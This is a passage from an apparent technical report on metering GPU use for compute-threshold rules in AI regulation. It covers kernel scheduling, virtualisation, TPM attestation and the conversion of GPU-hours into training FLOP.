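Windows has a milder version of this. According to Microsoft's *DXGKDDI_NOTIFYWORKSUBMISSION callback function (d3dkmddi.h)*, the kernel driver can mark a doorbell connection so that the application's library makes a system call after each submission. Microsoft advises driver writers to reserve this for rare cases, since regular use would defeat the purpose of direct submission. It would also be a weak way to meter an uncooperative tenant, because the GPU already has the work by the time the library makes the call, and the tenant controls the library.

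A more fundamental limit is that a watchpoint on the host's processor misses work submitted without that processor. AMD's user-mode queues let the GPU submit work to itself, and another queue or device can advance a queue's write pointer. To stop a queue that receives work this way, the kernel has to take it off the run list.

### Disengaged scheduling

The kernel can still control a GPU without registering every submission. Menychtas and colleagues designed disengaged scheduling for this purpose, with the kernel intervening only at intervals. They built a prototype, NEON, for Linux and NVIDIA's closed driver.

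To intercept requests, NEON removes the application's access to the page of memory that holds the doorbell. The application's next write to that page causes a page fault, which transfers control to the kernel. The kernel finds the value that the GPU will write to memory when it finishes the request, and decides whether to let the request through or hold it back. To let it through, the kernel allows that one write and then blocks the page again. A separate kernel thread checks for the completion value at least once a millisecond. To disengage, the kernel restores access to the page.

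The simplest of the three schedulers in the study gives programs turns of 30 milliseconds and intercepts every request. A program that can submit requests only during its own turn can still take more than its fair share of time. If each request takes 0.9 of a turn, the program can submit one at the start of its turn and another when the first finishes, with 0.1 of the turn left. The two requests take 1.8 turns, so the program uses 0.8 of a turn that belonged to another program.

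The scheduler corrects this by waiting for the second request to finish and recording the overrun. When the recorded overruns exceed a full turn, the program misses its next turn and the scheduler subtracts one from the record. In this example, the record is 0.8 after the first turn, so the program runs again, which raises the record to 1.6. The program then misses a turn, which lowers it to 0.6. If this continues, the program runs in five turns out of every nine, and its five turns of 1.8 add up to the nine it was due.

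The second scheduler achieves the same result without intercepting every request. During a program's turn, the kernel gives that program direct access to the GPU and blocks all others, so the kernel does not need to inspect what the program submits. At the end of the turn, the kernel waits for outstanding requests to finish and records any overrun. However, the GPU is idle whenever the program whose turn it is has no work for it.

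The third scheduler, disengaged fair queueing, lets programs use the GPU at the same time. It repeats a cycle:

1. The kernel blocks new requests and waits for the GPU to finish the old ones.
2. It gives each active program the GPU to itself and times its requests for 5 milliseconds or until it has observed a set number, usually 32.
3. From these samples, it estimates how much GPU time each program used since the previous cycle and adds the estimate to that program's running total.
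4. It denies access for the next period to any program whose total is too far ahead of the others.
5. It restores direct access for the rest, for five times as long as the sampling took.

The estimate in the third step assumes that the GPU takes one request from each program in turn. If program A's requests average 300 microseconds and program B's average 100, the kernel attributes three quarters of the time to A. For a 50-millisecond period of direct access, it counts 37.5 milliseconds against A and 12.5 against B.

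Menychtas and colleagues compared all three schedulers with unrestricted direct access. The figures below for shared use show how much of the GPU's combined output each scheduler lost when two programs ran together.

| Scheduler | Slowdown of a program running alone | Average loss in shared use | Largest loss in shared use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, with every request intercepted | Up to 40% | 19% | 42% |
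| Turns, with direct access | Generally no more than 2% | 10% | 35% |
| Disengaged fair queueing | No more than 5% | 4% | 18% |

The first column is the study's best evidence of how much kernel mediation slows programs, since it compares the same programs on the same GPU with and without interception. Programs with requests of 100 to 200 microseconds slowed the most, while one whose requests averaged 637 microseconds slowed only a little. The researchers chose programs with small requests, so large matrix multiplications should slow even less.

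The new schedulers also made sharing much fairer. With unrestricted access, a program that made small requests could run more than ten times slower when it shared the GPU with one that made large requests. Under the new schedulers, two competing programs generally each ran at about half speed, as expected when they share the GPU equally.

Some of the prototype's difficulties have since eased. The GTX 670 had no documented way to interrupt a request, so NEON had to kill any program whose request ran too long. AMD's user-mode queues and Microsoft's design both support interruption. Menychtas and colleagues also had to reverse engineer how NVIDIA's driver laid out its queues, and they warned that a production system could not rely on such methods. NVIDIA published the source code of its kernel driver in 2022, which allowed Yan and colleagues to trace the queues so completely.

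### Is sampling accurate enough for a limit?

Disengaged scheduling shows that the kernel can control which programs may run, and track the total time they use, without registering each submission. However, it was designed for fairness, and a scheduler can tolerate errors that would matter in metering. If a program gets slightly too much GPU time in one period, the scheduler can hold it back in the next, but the usage counted against an allowance has to add up correctly over months.

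Random errors matter little. Two programs under disengaged fair queueing complete a cycle about every 60 milliseconds, which is 1.44 million cycles a day. If each estimate were wrong by 20% in a random direction, independently of the others, the error in the day's total would be less than 0.02%.

Errors that always go in the same direction do not average out, however long the meter runs. If the samples consistently recorded only 80% of a tenant's true use, that tenant could use 6,250 GPU-hours on an allowance of 5,000.

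The study found errors of this kind. In one test, a graphics program's requests completed at about a third of the rate of its competitor's, contrary to the assumption that the GPU takes one from each in turn. If A's longer requests in the example above also completed a third as often as B's, each program would use 25 milliseconds of the period, but the kernel would charge A one and a half times its true use and B only half. Programs that combined computing with graphics caused similar problems because they used more than one queue and did not keep them all busy. One such program slowed down by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, while its competitor slowed by 2.3 to 2.7. The scheduler was meant to give them equal time, so a ledger based on its estimates would presumably have recorded equal use.

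Sampling also relies on a program behaving the same way between samples as during them. If a program's activity follows a regular cycle, the samples could repeatedly catch an unrepresentative part of it by accident, and a tenant could try to cause this deliberately. Menychtas and colleagues suggest making the timing and length of the samples more random. That would make accidental errors less likely and make it harder for a tenant to prepare for a sample, though they did not test it against a program designed to mislead the scheduler.

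The scheduler moves an inactive program's total forward to keep up with the active ones, so that the program cannot save up unused time and claim it all at once. Counting that total against an allowance would charge the tenant for time it had not used, so the meter would also need a second total without this adjustment.

Most of these errors concern how to divide one GPU's time among several programs. A large training run normally has its GPUs to itself, so the kernel can charge the tenant for all the time its queues are on the run list. This gives a safe upper limit without sampling, because the GPU cannot have been busy for longer than that. If four tenants share a GPU, the same method could charge each of them for the full day, for a total of four days. The kernel could avoid this by giving the tenants separate turns, but this would leave the GPU idle some of the time.

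If the rule covered only busy time, sampling could work well for a tenant with a whole GPU. Suppose the kernel checks once a minute, at moments the tenant cannot predict, whether the GPU is busy. Over 30 days, this gives 43,200 checks. If the GPU is busy 60% of the time and the checks are independent, the estimate should be within about half a percentage point of the truth 95% of the time. A limit on GPU-hours could easily allow for that margin.

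### How much rests on the vendor's firmware

The kernel needs information from the GPU even to check whether the GPU is working. NEON looked for completion values in memory that the application shared with the GPU. Menychtas and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious application might forge these values, and expected a production system to query the GPU directly. AMD has since added a protected marker for its user-mode queues. When the GPU reaches the marker, it writes an increasing number to memory that the application can read but not change, so the kernel can rely on the number as evidence that the GPU reached that point. But the application decides where to put the markers, and a marker does not show how much computing came before it.

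Only the hardware or its firmware could provide an exact count of each queue's busy time. Menychtas and colleagues asked vendors to have the GPU maintain each program's cumulative use, indicate whose requests were pending or running, and state in every completion notice what resources were used. With these readings, the kernel would no longer need to estimate use from samples, and most of the errors described above would disappear. Some Linux drivers export usage statistics that provide part of this information.

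The kernel also needs the firmware to carry out its decisions. On AMD's GPUs, the kernel driver can take a queue off the run list, but the firmware moves queues in and out of the hardware slots. If an interruption fails, the driver can only reset the queue. Zheng and colleagues, whose hooks in NVIDIA's driver set time slices through the firmware, include that firmware among the components their system must trust.

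A kernel meter for user-mode queues therefore depends partly on the chip's firmware. The firmware measures running time and enforces suspension, while the kernel attributes the use to a tenant and determines whether the tenant may continue. A provider can accept this dependence because tenants normally cannot replace firmware signed by the manufacturer, and the provider already relies on that firmware to keep tenants' data separate. The provider would still have to test the readings, since a counter accurate enough for choosing the next queue may lose time when queues switch or a GPU resets. AMD's documentation so far describes little that a provider could test. A planned call for querying a user-mode queue, still marked as work in progress, reports whether the queue is healthy but not how long it has run.

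## Who controls the kernel that does the counting

A kernel can observe a GPU's queues only if it contains the GPU's driver, and a provider can rely on its records only if the tenant cannot change the kernel. Containers meet both conditions, but a virtual machine runs the tenant's own kernel. Whether the provider can still meter such a tenant depends on how the hypervisor shares the GPU.

### What passthrough leaves to the host

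With passthrough, the hypervisor gives one virtual machine direct control of a whole GPU. Hypervisors often do this by mapping the device into the virtual machine, according to *Fair scheduling of GPU computation time in virtualized environments*, a master's thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (Fleig, 2016). The guest then uses the GPU as if it were attached to a physical machine, with little or no loss of speed, but nobody else can use it. A developer training a large model would rarely want to share a GPU, so passthrough suits the tenants that compute rules are about.

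The tenant installs NVIDIA's driver in the guest kernel, and the system calls that create contexts, queues and memory allocations go no further than that kernel. Broadcom's *Virtual machine not utilizing attached NVIDIA GPUs despite hardware visibility*, a support article for the vSphere hypervisor, states that once the guest detects the GPU, the guest operating system and NVIDIA's drivers control its allocation, scheduling and use.

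The host also loses its readings from passthrough GPUs. NVIDIA's command-line tool nvidia-smi lists each GPU with its temperature, power draw, memory use and utilisation. According to NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance*, the tool leaves out passthrough GPUs when run on the hypervisor, and only the guest can monitor their performance. An early edition of NVIDIA's *GRID Software Management SDK* had the same restriction on managing these GPUs.

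A provider could ask the guest for readings, but they would come from software that the tenant can replace. In *Breaking the Tradeoff*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues describe Ghost, a GPU-sharing system that they built into the kernel part of NVIDIA's driver and tested on a machine in Google's cloud. They could load their own version of the driver there, and a tenant could do the same to remove a meter.

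### Billing for possession

The host still records which virtual machine holds which GPU. Virtuozzo's *Configuring GPU metering* describes a meter in cloud management software that uses such records. The metering service polls the virtual machines, typically every five minutes, and stores the number of GPUs allocated to each project at that moment. It totals allocations across all hosts in a cluster and treats passthrough and virtual GPUs alike. It counts every virtual machine with a GPU attached, except those the provider has shelved, since shelving releases their GPUs.

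Suppose a project has eight GPUs for 30 days. The service takes 8,640 samples, each showing eight GPUs, which comes to 5,760 GPU-hours. The figure would be the same whether the GPUs had trained a model all month or never run a program. In practice, a tenant can hold GPUs for much longer than it uses them. Liu and colleagues cite a production cluster at Alibaba where the GPUs' processing units were active less than 25% of the time for most of the period. A tenant with that pattern of use would pay for more than four hours for each hour the GPUs worked.

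The number of GPU-hours a customer has held still sets an upper limit on the compute they could have used, which can be checked against a threshold. If each GPU peaks at 10^15 FLOP per second, a customer with fewer than about 2.8 million GPU-hours cannot have reached 10^25 FLOP on the provider's machines.

Tenants cannot edit these records, but the records may still be incomplete. In Virtuozzo's software, an administrator has to define the GPU metrics and link them to the kinds of GPU on the hosts, so a kind that the administrator forgets would presumably go uncounted. Polling can also miss a virtual machine that exists for only a few minutes, but the provider could correct this from its log of starts and stops. For a job that lasts a month, polling every five minutes miscounts each GPU's time by at most five minutes.

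A cap based on possession is all or nothing. The provider can refuse to attach a GPU or shut down the virtual machine that has one, but it has no driver on the host that it could use to slow the work or limit the tenant's GPU time.

### Virtual GPUs and partitions

To share a GPU among virtual machines, the host has to keep some control of it. The host keeps the most control with API remoting, in which a replacement library in the guest forwards each call to software on the host. Only that software has access to the GPU, so a meter on the host could count every call. A tenant who discarded the library would have no GPU in the virtual machine to call directly, so this arrangement is much stronger than a library meter in a container. Fleig describes two drawbacks. Forwarding slows programs, by 1% to 21% in the improved version of a system named vCUDA, and applications can use only the programming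 interfaces that someone has reimplemented. Emulating a complete GPU for each guest avoids the second problem but can be far slower. On GPUvm, which works this way, several benchmarks took 80 times as long as without virtualisation.

Mediated virtual GPUs are a compromise in which the host handles the calls that set up resources and the guest then submits its work directly. *LoGV*, by Gottschlag, Hillenbrand and colleagues, presented an early research system of this type from Karlsruhe. As Fleig explains, a small driver in the guest forwards requests for queues and memory to the hypervisor. The hypervisor checks that each request stays within the virtual machine's own memory, has the host driver allocate the resource, and maps it into the guest.

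LoGV's hypervisor can also suspend a guest by replacing the mapping of its queue with an ordinary buffer in main memory. The guest keeps writing commands, but they do not reach the GPU until the hypervisor restores the mapping. Gottschlag and colleagues needed this to move virtual machines between hosts. A provider could use the same method to suspend a tenant that has reached its limit.

NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software User Guide* describes a commercial product in which a Virtual GPU Manager runs under the hypervisor and each guest loads an NVIDIA driver for its virtual GPU. Once a second, the host can read what percentage of the physical GPU's capacity each virtual GPU is using, so the provider can add the percentages up. A tenant whose virtual GPU shows 25% for an hour has used a quarter of a GPU-hour.

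The host can also list the applications in each guest, with their process numbers and names. The guest's kernel assigns the process numbers, so the guest's driver presumably supplies them to the host and a tenant could falsify them. A quota for the tenant as a whole doesn't need these numbers.

Single Root I/O Virtualization (SR-IOV) moves the division into the device. An SR-IOV device presents one physical function, which the host's driver uses to configure the device, and several virtual functions that look like separate devices. The hypervisor passes a virtual function to each guest, which operates it with its own driver. The provider can track how long each guest has a virtual function and limit how many it gets. Whether the provider can also measure use depends on what the device reports through the physical function. NVIDIA's tool has a field showing whether a host's virtual GPUs use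 SR-IOV, so a provider can have both the hardware division and the manager's readings.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides the chip itself into partitions, or instances, each with its own processing units and part of the device memory. An A100 can have up to seven. When the host sets the partitions, they cap the rate of computing without any scheduling. If a whole GPU performs at most 10^15 FLOP per second, a tenant with a seventh of it cannot exceed 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP in 30 days. However, Liu and colleagues note that changing the partitions typically requires a reset of the GPU, which ends the programs running on it.

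Partitioning a GPU can make its use harder to measure. In NVIDIA's examples, the ordinary utilisation reading for a virtual GPU on a MIG partition is "N/A". A separate set of readings, including how active the processing units are, works only if the virtual GPU has all of the partition's memory.

| Arrangement | Who holds the privileged driver | What the provider can count | What the provider can cap |
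|---|---|---|---|
| Container on the host's kernel | Provider | Use by each container, if the driver reports it | Access and memory; running time with a modified driver |
| Passthrough | Tenant | Hours of possession | Possession |
| Mediated virtual GPU | Provider on the host; the tenant has a second driver in the guest | Percentage of the GPU in use by each virtual machine | Access, memory and share of the GPU |
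| SR-IOV virtual function | Provider for the physical function; tenant for the virtual one | Hours of possession, plus what the device reports to the host | Number of virtual functions, and their resources if the device allows it |
| MIG partition set by the host | Provider for the partitioning; a guest has its own driver | Hours of possession of a known fraction; activity in some configurations | Fraction of the processing units and memory |

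Monfared and colleagues are more sceptical of all these mechanisms, arguing that partitioning does not reveal how anyone uses the resources and that virtualisation hides low-level telemetry. Their view is too pessimistic for a provider with NVIDIA's virtual GPUs, since the host gets a usable reading every second, but it is accurate for passthrough, the arrangement a large training run is most likely to use.

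### Finer counts from the host

Where the host has the privileged driver, researchers have measured GPU time more precisely than a percentage per second, without a system call for each submission. *LoGA*, a 2017 paper by Kehne, Rittinghaus and colleagues in Karlsruhe, uses a status register on the GPU that identifies the queue of the command now running. A thread in the host's kernel reads the register about once a microsecond. If the register changes to tenant A's queue at 100 microseconds and to tenant B's at 400, the thread records 300 microseconds of GPU time for A. The thread detects each change slightly late, but the delays at the start and end of a command cancel out on average.

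Constant polling would keep a processor core busy, so LoGA polls in short bursts with longer pauses between them. It can miss commands shorter than a microsecond, which Kehne and colleagues consider unimportant because most GPU programs run much longer. They found no measurable slowdown of applications, whereas the sampling in disengaged scheduling slowed some by more than 20%. Kehne and colleagues suggest using LoGA's readings for billing as well as scheduling, though a provider would first have to find an equivalent register on current GPUs.

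Fleig combined disengaged scheduling with LoGV to divide GPU time both among virtual machines and among the tasks inside them. In one design, a single scheduler runs in the hypervisor. The guest's driver reports which queues belong to which task, and the scheduler measures each task and, if necessary, blocks it by changing the mappings of its queues. Scheduling slowed programs by 2.17% on average. In the other design, each guest has its own scheduler, which measures and controls the guest's tasks without involving the hypervisor.

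The first design is safer for enforcing a tenant's quota. The hypervisor can identify which virtual machine owns each queue because it allocated the queue. False hints from the guest would change how the hypervisor divides the tenant's use among tasks, but not the total. A scheduler inside the guest would help the tenant manage its own programs, but the tenant could switch it off.

Ghost is for containers, where the host's kernel can set separate limits on memory and time. NVIDIA's firmware normally manages the page tables for device memory without exposing them to the driver. Ghost therefore redirects allocations to a type of memory that the GPU obtains only at first use. That first use causes a page fault, which the host's driver handles, so Ghost can attribute each page to the right container. If a container exceeds its limit, Ghost moves some of that container's data to main memory. This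 accounting reduces performance by about 1%.

To control GPU time, Ghost has a setting that immediately freezes a container's GPU work. The driver sends the firmware a request to take the container's queues off the run list, and the work stays suspended until an administrator reverses the setting. This is close to what a kernel meter needs to do when an allowance runs out. Ghost also reports how many GPU programs each container has submitted and finished.

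For this protection, Liu and colleagues treat tenants as untrusted users with no kernel privileges, and they trust the host's kernel, NVIDIA's driver, their own additions and the GPU's firmware.

### When the operator can change the host

An operator controls everything on that list except the firmware. It can change the kernel to leave some work uncounted, change the driver to return lower figures, or edit the report before sending it.

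Developers with their own data centres have a motive to falsify records, and so may a cloud provider that reports on its tenants, because it may not want to lose a large customer. The cloud provider would have to make its invoices agree with the false records, which gives an auditor something to check, but a developer that uses its own machines has no such invoices.

Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator would need two guarantees before relying on an operator's GPU readings. The operator must be unable to disable the readings or alter them in the hardware, and it must be unable to feed invented readings to the monitor. They argue that software alone cannot provide either guarantee. According to Monfared and colleagues, even the H100 doesn't meet this standard, because it has no built-in sealed log of its use and a host with sufficient privileges can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

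### How a host proves which software it started

Attestation solves part of the problem by letting an outside verifier check the operator's software. Servers commonly use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and has several special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them, which replaces the old value R with

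R′ = H(R ‖ m)

where m is the hash of the next component to run, ‖ joins the two values, and H is a hash function. Measured boot applies this operation as the machine starts:

1. The registers return to fixed starting values. The first code to run, which must be beyond the operator's control, hashes the main firmware, extends a register with the result, and then starts the firmware.
2. The firmware does the same with the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system.
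3. The boot loader does the same with the kernel and its settings.
4. The kernel does the same with the drivers and the metering service.

Each component's hash therefore goes into the register before the component can run. If the operator has removed the meter from the kernel, the third step produces a different hash, which changes the register's final value. The altered kernel cannot restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input that produces that value. Measured boot does not prevent the altered kernel from running. Secure boot can refuse software without an approved signature, but a server's owner can usually decide whose signatures the server accepts.

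Remote attestation then lets the verifier read the registers without trusting the host to report them correctly:

1. The verifier sends the host a fresh random number.
2. The TPM signs that number together with the register values, using a key that never leaves the TPM. This signed statement is a quote.
3. The host returns the quote and a log of the components it measured.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, and uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the key belongs to a genuine TPM.
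5. The verifier repeats the calculation with the hashes in the log. If the results match the registers, the operator has not altered the log.
6. The verifier compares each hash with a list of approved software.

The fresh number prevents the operator from replaying an old quote recorded while the machine was running the approved kernel. The TPM can also hold the meter's signing key and sign with it only when the registers contain the approved values, which ties the usage reports to the software that produced them.

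A complete scheme would involve several signatures, and each would tell the verifier something different.

| Signature | What the verifier learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's certificate for the TPM's key | The key belongs to a genuine TPM | Which host contains the TPM, and which GPUs that host has |
| TPM's quote | Which software the host measured since it started | Whether that software has flaws, or somebody changed it in memory afterwards |
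| Processor's report on a protected virtual machine | Which code the virtual machine started with, on a genuine processor | What the rest of the host is doing |
| GPU's attestation report | The GPU is genuine and runs particular firmware | What the host does with the GPU's readings |
| Meter's signature on a usage report | A holder of the meter's key signed this figure, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the figure was right |

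Besides checking signatures, a verifier has to know what each approved hash stands for, so somebody must inspect the kernel's source code and confirm that compiling it gives the same hash. Every security update produces a new kernel to approve, and if approval is delayed, the operator has to choose between a vulnerable kernel and an unapproved one. The approved kernel also has to block unapproved drivers and prevent even the administrator from modifying it while it runs. Linux has settings for both, but an undiscovered flaw could still let the operator change the running kernel without changing the registers.

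The verifier must also connect each TPM to a physical machine. An inspector could do this once, by recording which TPM and which GPUs are in each host. Without this record, the operator could answer the verifier from a compliant host while training on another.

### A genuine GPU and an honest count

A GPU's attestation report does not show that the host's software reports usage accurately. Suppose a GPU has been busy for 600 hours and signs a report confirming its model and firmware. A modified kernel could read the 600, write 300 into the usage report, and attach the GPU's genuine attestation. The GPU's signature would still verify because it does not cover the usage figure. For the verifier to detect the change, the GPU would have to sign the usage figure too, as in proposals for on-chip metering.

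A host that runs exactly the approved kernel can still report a wrong number, because the kernel gets its figures from the GPU's firmware. If the counter lost time during a reset, or a device between the GPU and the processor changed the figure in transit, the kernel signs the wrong number. Even a correct number may cover less than the verifier assumes, because a kernel that records how many hours a GPU was held does not record how busy it was.

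The two attestations become more useful if the host and the GPU also authenticate each other. The approved kernel checks the GPU's certificate and agrees on a secret key with the GPU, which then uses that key to protect each reading. Nobody between them could change a reading unnoticed. The verifier would still have to trust that the firmware's counter is accurate and that the operator cannot reset it.

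SAGE, a system by Ivanov and colleagues, lets a verifier check a program running on a GPU that cannot attest to anything itself. A trusted program in a protected area of the host's processor sends the GPU a small program and a series of random challenges. The GPU program computes a checksum over its own code, using all of the GPU's processing clusters and as many registers as possible. If the operator has altered it, the extra instructions either produce a wrong checksum or delay the answer by pushing data out of the registers into memory that takes about 30 cycles to reach instead of four.

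A correct and timely answer shows that the expected code controls the GPU. This code then agrees on a key with the trusted program, checks the hash of the user's GPU program, and runs that program. The verifier learns that the user's program is unmodified, that the GPU launched it, and that nobody interfered while it ran. Ivanov and colleagues demonstrated the method on an A100.

SAGE would not be enough to meter an operator. Its security depends on the GPU driver and the libraries that applications use to reach the GPU, which an operator might change. Ivanov and colleagues suggest moving them into the protected area in future work. SAGE can establish what one program did, but it does not prevent the operator from stopping that program. An operator could pass the test, end the session and use the GPU for something else. A meter would have to count that use, and the earlier checksum would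 not reveal it.

### The limits of confidential computing

Confidential computing protects a customer's work from the operator of the machine. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it, and on GPUs such as the H100 a secure channel extends this protection to work on the GPU. A regulator could try to use this by requiring the operator to run its jobs in protected virtual machines with an approved kernel and meter. The operator could not then use its control of the hypervisor to rewrite the count.

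This would not yet give a regulator a dependable meter, because NVIDIA's mode does not guarantee a full account of the GPU's use. Monfared and colleagues point out that attestation can show where a workload came from and that it runs in isolation, without showing how much it computes. The operator can also start the machine without the protection. The regulator would then receive no valid reports from it and would have to treat the gap as evidence of use.

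Monfared and colleagues also doubt that the protection would withstand a well-resourced operator. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected environments of Intel's and AMD's processors, and Monfared and colleagues cite practical, low-cost breaks that also bear on NVIDIA's confidential mode. They report that NVIDIA considers advanced physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour, to be outside the mode's scope.

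NVIDIA's exclusion is reasonable for the product's usual purpose. A bank that rents GPUs mainly wants protection from other tenants, intruders and curious administrators, and its cloud provider has little reason to take the servers apart. But when a regulator checks a developer's own data centre, the attacks that NVIDIA excludes matter most, because the adversary is the developer, who has unlimited time alone with the hardware.

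If the verifier has registered a separate key for each host, an operator who extracts one key can forge only that host's reports. Without a register, the operator could use one stolen key to sign reports for every host until the manufacturer revoked it.

### Whom a kernel meter can bind

Without attestation, a kernel meter can enforce limits on tenants but not on operators. A provider can limit memory and running time for tenants in containers, and the share of the GPU for tenants with mediated virtual GPUs. For tenants with passthrough access, it can limit only how many hours they have the GPU.

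With attestation, a provider could also measure how passthrough tenants use their GPUs. The hypervisor can give each virtual machine a virtual TPM, which the provider controls. The provider could then attach a GPU only to guests that had started an approved kernel with a meter in its driver. Tenants could run the same applications as before but could no longer choose their own kernel and driver, as some need to. Many providers would probably settle for counting hours.

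Attestation can also hold an operator to its declared software if the operator does not attack the hardware, whether the operator is a cloud provider reporting on its customers or a developer reporting on itself. A regulator could detect a modified kernel, a replaced driver or an edited report on any registered host. But it would still have no reading that was safe from the operator's influence, because the H100's counters are not. Like tamper evidence on chips, the scheme would work best for companies that want to prove their compliance. For an operator willing to tamper with its servers and keep inspectors out, the kernel's count would still be self-reported, even if it were signed.

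## Whether the readings match what a rule regulates

A kernel counts hours and bytes, while compute rules refer to FLOP used in training. Applying such a rule to even an untampered count requires converting hours into FLOP and then separating training from everything else the GPUs did.

### From GPU-hours to FLOP

For a group of identical chips, the conversion is

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × fraction of peak achieved

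The kernel or the provider's billing system supplies the first two quantities. The third comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, and the fourth depends on the program.

Suppose that 1,024 of NVIDIA's H100s train one model for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The peak of each chip in 16-bit arithmetic is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so together they can perform at most

1,024 × 2,592,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

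Real programs fall short of the peak because the arithmetic units often wait for data. At 40% of peak, which is close to the illustrative rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the total is about 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would then take about 286 days, compared with 114 days at peak.

The peak is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of FLOP per second) for the H100's 16-bit tensor cores, twice the figure above. The entry has an asterisk, and a data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that the starred figures assume sparsity and are half as high without it. Sparsity here means that half the entries in one of the matrices are zeros in a fixed pattern, so the chip can skip them. Training normally uses dense matrices, which lack this pattern and for which the peak is about 989 teraFLOPS. A verifier who missed the asterisk would conclude that the 1,024 chips could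 perform up to 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a month.

The peak also depends on the version of the H100, because NVIDIA has sold several. The figure of 1,979 is for the SXM version, built for large servers. For the PCIe card, which fits an ordinary expansion slot, NVIDIA lists 1,513, or about 757 without sparsity. With 1,024 of these cards, the monthly maximum falls to 2.0 × 10^24. A provider's inventory therefore has to record the exact version of each GPU.

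### What a busy hour contains

The most familiar reading of how hard a GPU is working is its utilisation. Monitoring software gets this reading from NVIDIA's GPUs through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). The *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines utilisation as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one GPU program was running. The sample period is between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product.

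By this definition, a program that occupies a single processing unit all day produces a reading of 100%, and so does one that occupies the whole chip. The memory reading similarly gives the share of time in which the GPU was reading or writing device memory, regardless of how much data it moved or how full the memory was.

Engineers also use "utilisation" for the fraction of peak that a program achieves, and the conversion needs this figure. In the example above, the GPUs might report 100% utilisation for the entire month while achieving 40% of peak. Using 100% in the formula would then overestimate the training compute by a factor of 2.5.

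The number of operations a chip can perform in a busy hour also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the program uses for each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them at once. The table below gives dense peaks in trillions of operations per second. The A100 figures are those Kimpson and colleagues used in their study of power meters. The H100 figures are for the SXM version, with NVIDIA's starred entries halved.

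| Arithmetic | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 19.5 | 67 |
| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format for tensor cores | 156 | 495 |
| 16-bit on tensor cores | 312 | 989 |
| 8-bit integers on tensor cores | 624 | 1,979 |

An A100 running at its peak rate for one hour performs 7.0 × 10^16 operations in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic or 1.1 × 10^18 in 16-bit tensor arithmetic. The kernel would record one busy hour in either case, although the second involves 16 times as many operations.

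Counting clock cycles instead of time removes only part of the error. The usage statistics in the Linux kernel documentation include busy cycles, which account for a GPU slowing its clock. But a cycle count doesn't show whether a program used 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, and the number of operations per cycle differs greatly between them. At 1,410 megahertz, the highest clock speed that Kimpson and colleagues recorded, the A100's peak is about 13,800 operations per cycle in 32-bit arithmetic and 221,000 in 16-bit.

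The legal wording can also affect which operations count. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the American executive order counted "integer or floating-point operations". The EU's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, so read literally, it leaves out work on 8-bit integers. The H100 can also do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic as fast as 8-bit integer arithmetic, and those floating-point operations would count under either rule.

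Another ambiguity is whether to count the operations that the chip executed or those that the training method required. Kimpson and colleagues call the first hardware operations and the second model FLOP. The two differ when a program repeats work. In a training step, the forward pass computes the model's output, and the backward pass works out how to change the weights. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. To save memory, developers sometimes discard the forward pass's intermediate results and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. If they repeat the whole forward pass, a step takes four units of computing instead of three, so the chip executes a third more operations than the method requires. A perfect counter on the chip would include these extra operations, and the rule would have to specify whether they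 count.

### Why hours give a better ceiling than a count

For an exact count, the verifier has to know what fraction of peak the program averaged, and any error in that fraction carries over to the total. If the verifier knew only that the 1,024 GPUs averaged between 30% and 50% of peak, the estimate would range from 0.8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A ceiling on training compute, like the one from a provider's billing records, requires only the GPU hours and the GPUs' peak speed. Counting only the hours the GPUs were busy, rather than all the hours the developer held them, lowers the ceiling and keeps it valid, because a GPU does no training when no program is running on it. This holds even for NVIDIA's crude utilisation figure, because all its errors overcount busy time.

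However, the ceiling leaves a wide range of cases undecided. At the H100's dense 16-bit peak, reaching 10^25 FLOP again takes about 2.8 million GPU-hours. At 40% of peak, it takes 7.0 million. A developer running at 40% whose total falls between those two figures is under the threshold but can't prove it from hours alone. For the cluster of 1,024 GPUs, that period runs from day 114 to day 286.

The ceiling also depends on which number format the verifier assumes. NVIDIA advertises the H100 partly for training in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the verifier cannot just assume 16-bit. Allowing for 8-bit work doubles the monthly ceiling to 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the cluster could then prove for only 57 days that it was below the threshold.

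International verification could use the same reasoning. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a data centre that keeps a register of the work its chips have done. Inspectors check the register, for example by repeating some of the work, and the data centre's operator then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this argument "non-trivial" for most methods of checking chip use.

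### What performance counters add and what they cost

Performance counters, which Heim and colleagues suggested as an alternative to billing records, could supply much of the missing information. They can record how many instructions of each kind a GPU program executed and how many bytes it moved. These counts show which number format the program used and what fraction of peak performance it reached.

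*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses these counters to check claims about a model without access to the model itself. The code, published as sept-usc's *Wave*, includes an experiment on an NVIDIA RTX 5080, a consumer GPU, that measures how the FLOP in a language model's matrix multiplications change with the number and width of its layers. The counter readings therefore give some information about the model's size.

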